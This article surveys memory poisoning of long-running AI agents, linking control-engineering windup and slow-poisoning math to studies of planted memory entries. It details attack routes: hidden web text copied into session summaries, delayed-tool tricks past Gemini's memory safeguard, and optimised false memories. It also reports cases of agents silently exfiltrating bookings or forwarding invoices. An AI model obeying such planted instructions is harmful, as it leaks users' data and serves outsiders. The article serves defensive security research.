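# How attackers push the accumulated memory of long-running AI agents to extremes, and how to limit it

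## What does it mean to saturate an agent's accumulated state?

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and carrying out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file, searching the web or sending an email. As it works, it accumulates a state, which *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes as the user's messages, the model's responses and the results of each action. The model retains nothing between calls, so earlier events can affect its next response only if the agent's software includes some account of them in the model's input. The maximum length of that input is called the context window.

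Agents that run for weeks therefore need persistent memory, which is storage outside the context window that the software writes to in one session and reads from in later ones. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant without persistent memory, which rediscovers the layout of the codebase every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build the previous Friday.

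Persistent memory also lets outsiders influence an agent long after it reads their content. Anyone who controls some of what the agent reads can change what it stores, which can change what it does a month later. Security researchers use the term memory poisoning for getting false or harmful content into persistent memory so that it affects later sessions. In the extreme case, called saturation, the attacker pushes the stored state so far that ordinary new evidence no longer changes what the agent does. The term comes from control engineering, where it describes a valve, motor or heater that has reached its limit, and where engineers have long dealt with a closely related fault called windup.

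### Four kinds of accumulated state

Accumulated state is anything an agent carries forward and updates over time. Whatever its form, each new state is produced from the old state and new input. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), writes this rule as M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t), where M_t is the memory after session t, τ_t is the full record of that session, and U is whatever extracting, merging or rewriting the memory software does. In Du's version, the update also depends on the agent's own action and its outcome, so memory affects the agent's actions, which in turn affect the next memory.

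The most familiar kind of accumulated state is memory records, which are separate entries that hold facts, past episodes or procedures. The simplest update appends an entry, though many systems also merge, rewrite and delete entries. At the start of a later session, the software retrieves a few entries that match the request and places them in the model's input. An attacker who wants to crowd out legitimate records therefore only has to fill those few places with their own entries, however large the store is.

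Summaries work differently because each one replaces what came before. When the history no longer fits in the context window, the agent runs compaction, which replaces the full history with a shorter account. Each new summary is made from the old summary and everything since, so any errors in the old one become part of the input to the next. Going back to the full record each time would be safer, but Tirmazi and colleagues show why deployed agents avoid it. With Claude Fable 5, producing a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history (a token is a word or part of one) costs about $13 and takes about 26 minutes, and the agent would have to do this at every query.

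Scores are the kind that most resembles an engineer's stored sum. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory store shared by several agents, each with a trust score that starts at 1.0 and changes by the rule

new trust = old trust + δ / (1 + 0.01n),

where δ is the size of the latest signal (+0.01 for consistent writes, −0.03 for flagged content) and n counts the signals so far. An agent whose trust drops below 0.3 loses the right to write or delete. The divisor is there for stability, but it has a price: after 100 signals, a new one moves the score only half as far as the first did. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes another route. Its basic trust score is the fraction of an agent's outcomes that proved correct, kept separately for each subject area, and it drifts back toward a neutral 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days.

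Learned preferences are what an agent has inferred about its user, such as a preference for terse feedback or for Rust over Go. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) sorts these inferences into stable, contextual and transient layers that fade at different rates. Its system overwrites a stable preference only after repeated strong evidence, so a single sentence can't change it. This rule would presumably also slow the correction of a false preference that had already reached the stable layer.

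### Windup, with a heater and a supplier

Many industrial controllers keep a running sum of past errors, which are the differences between the desired value and the measured one. In a survey quoted in *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), 97% of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper used proportional-integral-derivative control. The integral term in that design is the running sum. It is useful because even a small persistent error keeps adding to it until the controller's output is large enough to remove the error.

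Trouble starts when the equipment reaches its limit. Suppose a heater's output cannot exceed 10 units, and its controller sets the output equal to the stored sum, up to that limit. A window is open on a cold night, and the room stays one degree too cold for 100 minutes. The heater reaches full power in the tenth minute, but the sum keeps growing by 1 a minute until it reaches 100. Then someone shuts the window, and the room becomes two degrees too warm and, for simplicity, stays there. The sum now falls by 2 a minute. After 45 minutes it is down to 10, so the heater is still at full power. In the 46th minute the sum falls to 8 and the output drops.

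If the controller had capped the sum at 10, the first warm minute would have lowered it to 8 and the heater would have responded at once. The 90 units above the limit produced no heat and only delayed the response.

This is windup, in which a stored sum grows beyond what the output can use and delays recovery. Åström and Murray simulate it with a car on cruise control that meets a hill so steep that the throttle opens fully. The hill begins at 5 seconds and the car is back at its set speed by 25 seconds, but the stored sum still holds the throttle open, so the car overshoots and settles only at about 40 seconds. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), windup is the most frequently documented fault of integral control in heating and ventilation.

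The same numbers apply to a hypothetical purchasing agent that keeps a score for each supplier. It adds 1 for a good review, subtracts 2 for a complaint, and skips its checks on a supplier while the score is 10 or more. An attacker plants 100 good reviews. The tenth switches the checks off, and the other 90 have no visible effect. When the attacker stops and genuine complaints come in, the first 45 bring the score down to 10, so the agent still skips the checks. The 46th brings it to 8 and restores them. The agent's recovery time, meaning the number of honest inputs it needs before its behaviour returns to normal, is therefore 46 complaints. If the score were capped at 10, it would be one.

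A saturated score can cut off some of the evidence that would lower it, because the checks that the agent skips may be a source of complaints. The heater doesn't have this problem, since the room's thermometer keeps working while the heater is stuck.

Windup can happen without a literal running sum. Sarhadi (2026), in *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation*, notes that systems with slow internal dynamics can also wind up, and treats windup in general as an inconsistency between a controller's output and its internal state once the output saturates. That broader reading makes the idea worth trying on summaries and preferences.

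A score has already stuck in this way in software built around agents, with no attacker involved. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) replayed five runs of a coding agent through a monitor that kept a "frustration" score between 0 and 1 and raised an alarm at 0.7. In every run the score passed 0.7 between the 12th and 21st action, later reached 1.00, and stayed above the threshold to the end. The alarm fired on between 39% and 80% of all actions, too often to pick out the moments that needed attention. Modgil first blamed the agents for failing to recover, but a correction to the paper traces the problem to the monitor. Its decay rule never ran during the replays and none of its other rules could lower the score, so the score could rise to its cap but never fall. None of the 221 signals the monitor issued was negative, although the agents' text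 contained recovery-like language at 21 of 218 steps.

### The classical remedies

Engineers call methods that stop or undo windup anti-windup. The classical ones are simple:

- Clipping puts a fixed limit on the stored sum or on its contribution to the output.
- Pausing stops the sum from growing while the output is at its limit.
- Back-calculation feeds the excess back, subtracting from the sum a fraction of the difference between the output the controller computed and the output the equipment delivered.
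- Resetting returns the sum to an earlier or empty value.

Back-calculation is the least obvious of these. In the heater example, suppose that each minute the controller subtracts half of whatever the sum holds above 10. While the room is cold, the sum still gains 1 a minute, so it levels off at 12, where half of the excess of 2 cancels the gain. When the room turns too warm, the first minute removes 2 for the error and 1 for the excess, leaving 9, and the heater responds immediately. Åström and Murray warn against making the feedback too strong (here, subtracting too large a fraction), because measurement noise can then reset the sum when it shouldn't be reset. Pausing the sum unconditionally can lock in a bad value, so better versions block only the updates that would push the output further past its limit. For buildings, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* reports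 a preference for the cruder method of disabling the controller whenever the plant is off.

Each remedy has a counterpart for agents: limits on what one entry or one source can contribute, rules that block certain updates, and rollbacks to an earlier memory. Control engineering is a good place to look for these remedies because an agent can itself be modeled as a control system. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes an agent as a closed-loop system whose state includes the context window and any persistent memory, with the software around the model acting as the controller. On that account, a better model may make fewer errors, but how the system responds to an error depends on the software.

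### Where the comparison breaks down

The heater's sum has units, so we can tell how much larger 100 is than 10, but a stored sentence such as "this supplier has always been reliable" has no such scale, and it is unclear what it would mean to cap it at a tenth of its strength. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates drift by turning the text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together, and measuring the distance between the current memory and a reference record. This is workable, but it measures change in wording and meaning, and inserting one "not" can reverse an instruction while moving the embedding very little. A safer way to measure saturation in text is to test whether the agent acts differently when given ordinary contrary evidence.

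A thermostat also has a target and a thermometer, so its error is known, but an agent often has neither. Hossain and colleagues describe an assistant that has recorded a preference for detailed technical explanations and then, in week six, reads a sentence saying that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have changed jobs, may want brevity only in one kind of meeting, or may be joking, or the sentence may be an attacker's text inside a document the assistant retrieved. The assistant cannot tell from that one turn which of these is true. Back-calculation works because the controller can compute exactly how far its output exceeds the limit, but nobody can compute the excess here because the user's true preference can't be observed.

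The main difference between an attacker and a hill or an open window is that the attacker can plan. An attacker can learn where a cap lies, stop just below a detector's threshold, or come back after a reset. In the supplier example with the score capped at 10, two more planted reviews undo each complaint, so a cap that fixes windup may still fail against an attacker who keeps going. Hossain and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, including its released model weights, which seems the right assumption for any remedy that people will publish and copy.

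Accumulated state can also help defend a system. In control engineering, *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (Umsonst and Sandberg, 2021) tested an attack that feeds a controller false sensor readings while trying to evade detection. Integral action slowed the attacker down, and the attacker could not stay hidden without perfect knowledge of the controller's state. Similarly, a memory that changes slowly is harder to push, and an attacker who cannot see it has to guess how far it has moved.

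### What the attacker can do, and two ways of doing it

Papers differ widely in how much they assume an attacker can see and change. The most useful case for long-running agents is an outsider who can add inputs but cannot edit the agent's stored state. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the attacker cannot read or modify the agent's memory, change its system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer), pose as the user or watch the model's reasoning. The attacker can only influence material the agent handles in its normal work, such as web pages, emails, documents and tool output. If the stored state includes scores, a supplier or another agent can also influence it through ordinary participation, by earning or buying ratings.

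Two quite different attacks fall within these limits. In a single plant, the attacker gets one piece of content into memory that is strong enough to change the agent's behaviour by itself. In a slow push, the attacker adds many unremarkable inputs that together change the state. The supplier example is a slow push. Deleting one of the 100 planted reviews leaves the score at 99, so the agent still needs 45 complaints before it resumes its checks. A single plant could have the same effect without any accumulation, through one stored note claiming that the purchasing department has waived checks on this supplier. Deleting that note would end the effect, provided the agent had not copied the note elsewhere. A filter that inspects each write has a fair chance of catching the note but is much less likely to catch the reviews, since each of them might be genuine.

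Most of the published evidence concerns attacks that plant a single item. Yang and colleagues append one text to one tool result and do not intervene in the remaining sessions. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies a fabricated memory about the user that lies dormant until a later conversation retrieves it. GPT-5.5 stored such memories in up to 99.8% of attempts, though this figure does not measure later harm. Dash and colleagues state explicitly that the attacker needs only one successful write.

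Accounts of gradual attacks often rely on examples of a single injection. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of a widely used agent, describes adversaries who gradually poison an agent's state, but its demonstration implants one fabricated policy rule. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) distinguishes shaping behaviour over time from planting memories, but its example is hidden instructions in a single shared document. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, come closer to describing a gradual attack. They warn that a cluster of subtly biased memories may change an agent's behaviour long before any one entry triggers a safety classifier, but they present this as a possibility and do not measure how many such memories it would take.

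Some attacks fall in between. *MemPoison* (2026) tests what it calls compositional corruption, which Yang and colleagues summarise as records that pass a filter one at a time but become harmful when the agent retrieves them together. Dash and colleagues describe an attacker who uses many inputs to plant one record, repeating a claim across several sources so that the model treats the repetition as a sign of importance and stores the claim when it compacts the history. A single planted record can also multiply through the agent's own update rule, without further action by the attacker. Yang and colleagues track cases in which an agent retrieves a poisoned record, acts on it, and writes the outcome back to memory as a new entry.

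## How many inputs does it take to drag a running average?

The planted reviews in the supplier example went into a plain sum, so each of them counted in full. Many systems store an average instead, which is harder to push because earlier inputs dilute the effect of each new one. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated exactly how much harder for one simple learner, an anomaly detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything too different. They analysed an attacker who pushes the average slowly and can only add inputs.

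### The detector and the best attack on it

The detector represents each network request as a point (a list of numbers) and stores the average of the points it has learned from, called the centre. It accepts a new point within a fixed distance r of the centre; otherwise, it discards the point and raises an alarm. Each accepted point updates the centre, so the detector can follow gradual changes in traffic. The attacker wants to move the centre until the detector accepts a target point that was initially outside this radius, such as a request that breaks into a web server.

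Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by relative displacement, which is how far the centre has moved towards the target, counted in radii:

D_i = (c_i − c_0) · a / r

Here c_0 is the original centre, c_i is the centre after i inputs, and a is the unit vector from c_0 towards the target. The dot product measures only movement along a. A target 4 radii from the original centre requires a displacement of 3, because the detector accepts anything within 1 radius of the current centre.

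The attacker's best next input is always at the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the centre to the target. The detector discards any point farther than r from the current centre c_i, so every accepted point can be written as c_i + b, where b is a vector no longer than r. If the point has weight 1/n in the average, it moves the centre by b/n. The centre moves farthest toward the target when b has length r and points straight at the target. This also shifts the edge of the accepted region, so the next input can be slightly more extreme than the last.

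The radius thus works as a cap on the rate of change, because no single input can move the centre by more than r/n.

### Remembering, forgetting and sharing

Suppose the detector starts with n honest points and never forgets anything. The first attack point has weight 1/(n+1), the next 1/(n+2), and so on, so after i attack points the centre has moved by

1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n) radii.

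Shifting the average by D radii takes at least n(e^D − 1) attack points. For n = 100 and a shift of 3 radii, that is about 1,909. The number grows exponentially with D because the attacker's earlier points add to the weight that later ones must move. Nelson and Joseph published this result in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov give another proof. In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues described "boiling frog" attacks, which gradually poison a network anomaly detector. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* lists their work among the few earlier studies of poisoning, all on simple anomaly detectors.

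A detector that never forgets also becomes slow to follow honest changes, which defeats the purpose of continuous learning. Practical systems therefore limit their memory. The simplest rule keeps n fixed:

new centre = old centre + (new point − old centre) / n

Every attack point now moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, however many came before it, so after i points the centre has moved D_i = i/n radii. With n = 100, the same shift of 3 radii takes 300 points.

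Dropping a random stored point instead gives the same result on average. Dropping the oldest point, as a "last 100 inputs" window does, makes the attack easier. The first points dropped are honest ones behind the moving centre, so removing them pushes it further towards the target. If the honest points sit at the original centre, about 170 attack points are enough to move the centre 3 radii.

Kloft and Laskov had some hope that dropping the stored point most similar to each new one would limit the attack, since it should keep the memory diverse. When they simulated 500 attack points against 100 stored ones, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points. On data with few dimensions, the rule resisted the attack about as well as never forgetting, but on data with many dimensions it did worse than the simple fixed-n rule.

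So far every new input has come from the attacker. Now let a share v come from the attacker and the rest from honest users, whose points average out at the original centre. With the fixed-n rule, an attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n. An honest point pulls it back, on average, by D/n, since the pull is proportional to how far the centre has strayed. The expected change per input is

(v − (1 − v)D) / n,

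which falls to zero at D = v/(1 − v). The centre approaches that displacement and stays there, however long the attack lasts. A 10% share ends at 0.11 radii and a 50% share at 1. The full formula for the expected displacement after i inputs is

E(D_i) = (1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i) · v/(1 − v).

With n = 100 and an attacker who supplies 10% of inputs, the centre covers half of its eventual distance in about 77 inputs, about eight of them from the attacker. The window size n affects only how fast the centre covers the full distance.

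The table shows how many inputs an attacker needs to move the average by several distances. The attack-point columns assume that n = 100 and that the attacker supplies every new input. The last column gives the attacker's share of inputs at which the expected displacement levels off at that distance.

| Shift needed (radii) | Points needed, nothing forgotten | Points needed, fixed n | Share needed among honest inputs, fixed n |
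|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 20 | 18 | 15% |
| 1 | 172 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,909 | 300 | 75% |
| 6 | 40,243 | 600 | 86% |

### What forgetting costs and what it buys

A learner that forgets old inputs can adapt to honest change, but for the same reason an attacker can drag it with few inputs. A larger window slows the attack, as Kloft and Laskov suggest, but it slows honest adaptation by the same factor. The table also shows that a long memory helps only against distant targets. For a target 0.18 radii away, the attacker needs two extra points if the learner remembers everything.

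Forgetting does speed up recovery. Suppose an attacker moves the centre by 1 radius and then stops, and every honest input after that falls exactly on the original centre. The detector that never forgets now holds 272 points, 172 of them planted, and it needs another 272 honest inputs to move halfway back. The detector with fixed n needs 69. The same trade-off applies to decay as a defence for agents.

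Neither detector recovers once its centre has moved more than 2 radii. All the honest points lie within 1 radius of the original centre, so every one of them then falls outside the accepted region. The detector raises an alarm at each honest input and learns from none of them. This is the strictest form of saturation, and the acceptance test causes it, because the test that limits the attacker to small steps also rejects the honest inputs that would move the centre back.

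### Assumptions, and a stop on false alarms

The bound v/(1 − v) assumes that the detector accepts honest inputs however far the centre has moved, which conflicts with the previous point. Kloft and Laskov make this assumption for simplicity and then drop it. Without it, the detector rejects some honest inputs as the centre drifts, so fewer of them pull the centre back and the attacker can move it faster. The 75% in the table therefore overstates how safe the defender is.

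Their remedy is to watch the false alarms. In the extended model the detector accepts honest points only within the current radius. If it rejects more than a fraction α of them, the defender treats this as an attack and resets the centre to a safe earlier position. The expected displacement then stays below

(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

With a 10% attacker share and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, the ceiling is 0.117 radii, compared with 0.111 in the simpler model, so the stop restores almost all of the original guarantee. But it only works if someone knows which alarms are false, and too strict a limit would leave learning switched off most of the time.

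The other assumptions matter too:

- The initial data are clean, and honest inputs keep the same average throughout, so there is no real change for the detector to follow. The false-alarm result also needs honest inputs to be spread symmetrically along the direction of attack.
- The attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the current centre. This overestimates most attackers.
- Each input has the same independent chance of coming from the attacker. An attacker who can choose the timing breaks this assumption. With n = 100, an attacker who stays silent for 900 honest inputs and then sends 100 in a row has a 10% share overall, but moves the centre by a full radius.
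- The bound is an average over many possible runs. The spread around it shrinks as n grows, so a small window can stray further by luck.

### Tests on real web traffic

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute and randomly chose 2,950 of them to serve as normal traffic. For the attacks, they used 20 real exploits from Metasploit, a standard security-testing toolkit. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

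In one experiment, the attacker supplied all new inputs to a detector that held 250 requests and dropped the stored request most similar to each new one. All 20 exploits got through, after the attacker had overwritten between 2% and 35% of the stored requests, or roughly 5 to 88. The attack progressed linearly, as predicted, but at about half the rate given by the fixed-n formula. Kloft and Laskov attribute the difference to the compromises needed to build valid web requests.

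These numbers are small because the exploits did not look very unusual. They lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the accepted region, and at such short distances a long memory gives almost no exponential protection.

The attacker-share formula gave more protection. Solving it for v shows that the smallest share that can reach a displacement D is D/(1 + D), which came to between 5.5% and 15.2% for the 20 exploits. Kloft and Laskov then simulated attacks with the exploits at the two ends of that range, against a detector using the fixed-n rule. The results closely matched the theory, despite its many simplifications. The exploit that should need 15.2% failed at a 14% share and succeeded at 16%, and the one that should need 5.5% failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

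How hard it is to obtain such shares depends on the system. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating 5% to 20% of a busy website's traffic could be prohibitively expensive. But an agent's score for a small supplier may be based on a dozen reviews, and an attacker could write half of them in an afternoon.

### Neural networks were harder to drag, at first

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried slow poisoning on a more complex model of normal behaviour than a centre and a radius. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The network monitored sensor readings from a small water treatment plant built for research, and it raised an alarm when its reconstruction was too far off. Like the simpler detector, it retrained on new data that had not set off an alarm. The attacker knew everything about the network and controlled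 one sensor. They falsified its readings a little more each time, aiming for a false water level that would make a tank overflow or run dry.

None of the ten attacks worked at full size. The network could not learn to accept such large deviations without also raising alarms on clean data. When Kravchik and Shabtai made the attacks smaller, four went undetected, including one that the detector missed even without poisoning. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of the four, and a stricter alarm threshold stopped the fourth.

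*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020), a follow-up ten months later, considerably weakened that conclusion. It tested seven attacks on the same plant's data, each against four versions of the detector that used shorter or longer stretches of readings. One simple method takes the largest step towards the target that the detector will accept, waits for retraining and repeats, much like the edge-of-the-radius strategy above. It succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations, while a more elaborate gradient-based method succeeded in 20.

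The two studies are hard to compare directly. The earlier one used the recorded attacks, in which the false readings often lay far outside the range seen in training. The later one reconstructed the attacks from normal data, because the true readings during the recorded attacks were unknown. Together they suggest that a neural network's resistance depends heavily on the size of the attack and on how the detector is set up. Kravchik and colleagues also report that the attacker often needed more poisoned data than there was training data.

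Kravchik and colleagues found that lowering the alarm threshold made poisoning harder, much as a smaller radius would in the simple detector. If we halve the radius in the earlier example, a target that was 4 radii away is now 8 away and requires a displacement of 7. The attacker then needs 700 points instead of 300 if n is fixed, and about 110,000 instead of 1,909 if nothing is forgotten. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms. The researchers also ran two detectors side by side on artificial signals, one checking short stretches and the other long ones, and either could raise an alarm. An attack that needed 8 poisoned samples against the first alone and 5 against the second alone needed 62 against the pair.

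### Which kinds of agent state do the formulas fit?

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so applying the results to agents is an inference. The preprint of *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) does mention reputation systems among the applications where learning is open to abuse, and the formulas fit best when applied to scores.

In SuperLocalMemory's trust rule, described earlier, for example, the divisor grows with every signal, so N consistent writes add up to about ln(1 + N/100). The formula is the same for a detector that starts with 100 points and never forgets, and the rule has the same strength and weakness. A new agent would lose write access after about 27 flagged writes. An agent that already has 1,000 signals, with its trust still at the starting value, would lose it after about 290.

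A five-star average usually accepts any rating from one to five, so the attacker can post five stars from the start, without following a moving edge. But the fixed scale limits the damage, unlike a running total with no upper limit, such as the one in the supplier example. If honest reviews average 3 stars and 10% of all reviews are planted fives, the average settles at 3.2. If 50% are planted, it settles at 4.

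Some systems represent a user's interests as the average embedding of the items that user has chosen. If such a system ignores choices too far from the current profile, it works almost exactly like the detector described here, and an attacker who can influence those choices could shift the profile in small steps.

The formulas apply only loosely to memory stored as text. They assume that each input has limited influence, at most r/n, but nothing guarantees this when a language model rewrites a summary or reads its notes. One sentence among a hundred may have no effect, or it may determine what the agent does next. The formulas fit even less well when the agent uses retrieval, because it then reads only a few matching entries instead of averaging over its memory.

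## How do outsiders get content into an agent's memory, and how long does it last?

An attacker needs many inputs to move a running average far, but may need only one to change a text memory. For that entry to work, the agent must store it, retrieve it in a later session, and act on it. The attack's success rate is the product of the rates at each step. If an agent stores half of all planted entries, retrieves half of those, and acts on half of what it retrieves, one attempt in eight succeeds.

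Yang and colleagues describe an email claiming that the user wants the agent to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory might obey and leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference may forward every later invoice too. The studies that follow an entry through all three stages mostly use a single planted entry like this one, so they give little evidence about repeated small writes.

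### How the entry gets written

The attacker cannot edit the memory, so the agent has to write the entry itself. Dash and colleagues describe four ways in which this happens:

- Explicit instructions: something the agent reads tells it to remember a claim, and the agent stores the claim as told.
- Standing policies: the system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant or important. The attacker then needs no command, only a false statement that looks worth keeping.
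- Compaction: when the agent condenses its history, it may carry planted text into memory along with everything else.
- Learning from experience: after finishing a task, the agent writes up the steps as a reusable procedure, often called a skill. If one of the steps came from the attacker, the skill includes it.

Some of these routes are much harder to filter than others. A command to remember something looks suspicious on a web page, but a false statement about how to reconnect to the office Wi-Fi looks like ordinary documentation. Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed to stop prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. The best filter detected 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns, such as explicit commands or heavy repetition, but only 42.5% of attacks disguised as facts, past successes or routine procedures. Adapting it to memory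 poisoning did not raise the lower figure.

An attacker can also get around a safeguard by delaying the write. Google's Gemini generally did not call its memory tool while processing untrusted material. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a document that got past this safeguard. When the user asked for a summary, hidden text in the document led Gemini to end the summary with an instruction to save false details about the user if their next reply was a word such as "yes", then a question inviting that reply. When the user answered, Gemini treated the save as the user's own request. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, and Gemini showed a notice when it saved a memory.

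In October 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an attack that used the session summary instead. The target was a travel assistant that the team had built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service that summarises each session and adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions. In the demonstration, a user gave the assistant a link to a web page with hidden text. The text imitated the markers that separate a conversation from the summariser's instructions, so the summarising model treated part of the page as an instruction and copied it into the summary. The assistant behaved normally for the rest of the session. When the user came back days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and silently sent the details to the attacker's server. Unit 42 had left Amazon's optional safety filters off, and Amazon replied that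 turning them on provides effective protection.

### The same model in two different agents

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, to measure how often attacks succeed. In each case, an agent does an everyday task, such as handling an email or running a script, and the task material contains one planted instruction. A language model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the instruction or a paraphrase of it. The researchers also give the agent a related request in a new session and check whether its response reflects the instruction.

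The attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent wrote the instruction to memory, averaged 50.46%. The retrieval success rate averaged 41.05%. It is the share of those written entries that influenced the later response, so it covers action as well as retrieval.

Both agents tested were far from these averages. OpenClaw stored 34% of the planted instructions, and 17% of the stored instructions affected the later session. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, stored 67%, and 65% of the stored instructions affected the later session. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the products gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

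Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from the software around it. HERMES has a looser policy about what to save and compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent decides to search it.

A high write rate is also a poor guide to an attack's effect. On OpenClaw, conditional instructions like the one in the Gemini demonstration got into memory in 68% of cases but influenced only 14% of the follow-up sessions. Direct commands got in just 18% of the time, but 44% of the ones that got in had an effect.

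Other models might give different results. The benchmark also simplifies delivery for email, Slack and web browsing by placing the planted text, labelled as untrusted, next to the user's request, so the agent does not have to fetch it.

### A memory that waits for the right question

Pulipaka and colleagues looked for a wording that an attacker could reuse in what they call sleeper memory poisoning. One language model proposed wordings and a second criticised the ones that failed. The researchers then tested the best wording on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal attributes. In the other 200, it was about an action, such as always uploading exported files to an outside address.

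GPT-5.5's 99.8% write rate, mentioned earlier, is for preference memories when the model manages its own memory. For action memories, the rate was 91.5%. These rates depend heavily on the optimised wording. An older attack that hid the claim in a fake user review achieved only 4.2% and 2.5%, respectively. The rates also depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest of the six models tested, at 64.2% for preference memories and 6.5% for action memories.

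In some products, a separate model called a memory manager writes the memories. In this study the manager saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the false claim had to appear in the reply before it could be stored. GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75.0% and 46.5%. In a smaller test with five managers, the share of false memories stored, averaged over the six assistants, ranged from 24% to 64% depending on the manager.

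To test the later stages, the researchers themselves put the false memories among benign ones and opened a new conversation. A separate model, which chose the memories to retrieve, picked the false one 90% to 98% of the time when the new request was related to it and 3% to 18% when it was not. Once the action memory was in the context, agents carried out or attempted the intended action in 60% to 89% of related tasks and 6% to 17% of unrelated ones.

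A cruder retrieval method is less selective. Searching by embedding and always returning the five closest entries, even when none were relevant, also brought up the action memories in 98% to 99% of unrelated tasks.

Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated how often an attack succeeded at all three stages (storage, retrieval and action) for five of the models. With GPT-5.5 and related tasks, the agent stored 79% of the action memories, the retrieval model selected 98.7% of those, and the agent acted on 83.3% of what it retrieved, so about 65% of attempts succeeded. The combined rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3%. Nearly all of Claude's resistance came at the storage stage. When the researchers supplied the false memory themselves, Claude acted on it in 60% of related tasks. An agent like this has little protection against a false entry that gets into its memory another way.

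Warning a model not to store memories from documents helped, but unevenly. With one automatically optimised warning, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% of the false preferences, but it stored 64.6% when the researchers let the attack adapt. Labelling the document as untrusted and marking where it began and ended kept Kimi at 3.2% even against an adapted attack, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still stored 67.4%.

The researchers also repeated 25 successful attacks by hand on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the false memories and Kimi stored 22. This confirms that the attack works on real products, but the rates are inflated because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

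### What one insertion does to later tasks

MPBench and the sleeper study each cover one later session. Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to follow a planted text for longer. Its agents work through a series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, with a fresh context window for each task. The single planted text normally appears in the first session. The main measure is the share of all later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as sending a particular email or making a small payment.

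The table gives this share for five memory systems, all used with GPT-5.6 Luna. In the first two columns, each series of tasks comes from one area of work, and "optimised" means another model had refined the planted text for that memory system. The last two columns mix all four areas. In the final column, the memory held about 48 ordinary conversations before the attack.

| Memory system | One area, plain text | One area, optimised text | Mixed areas | Mixed areas, after a long history |
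|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

Storage explains little of the variation. With plain text, four of the systems stored some form of the planted content in at least about 98% of runs, while Mem0, which extracts separate facts from each session, did so in 61%. Retrieval varied much more, with A-MEM retrieving planted content in 90% of later sessions and Graphiti in only 33%. Graphiti keeps the full session but returns only the facts it has extracted, and in one inspected run those facts didn't include the planted instruction.

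Even when an agent retrieved the plain text, it did what the attacker wanted less than a quarter of the time. The rates in the sleeper study were higher, at 60% to 89%, probably because its researchers had optimised the attack and matched the later tasks to the planted memory.

The effect usually faded. In the mixed series, which ran for up to 60 sessions, every system except Letta had a smaller share of affected tasks more than 30 sessions after the insertion than in the first ten. Letta's share stayed at around 15%. Letta supplies a small core memory to the agent in every session, so an instruction stored there reaches the agent without having to be retrieved.

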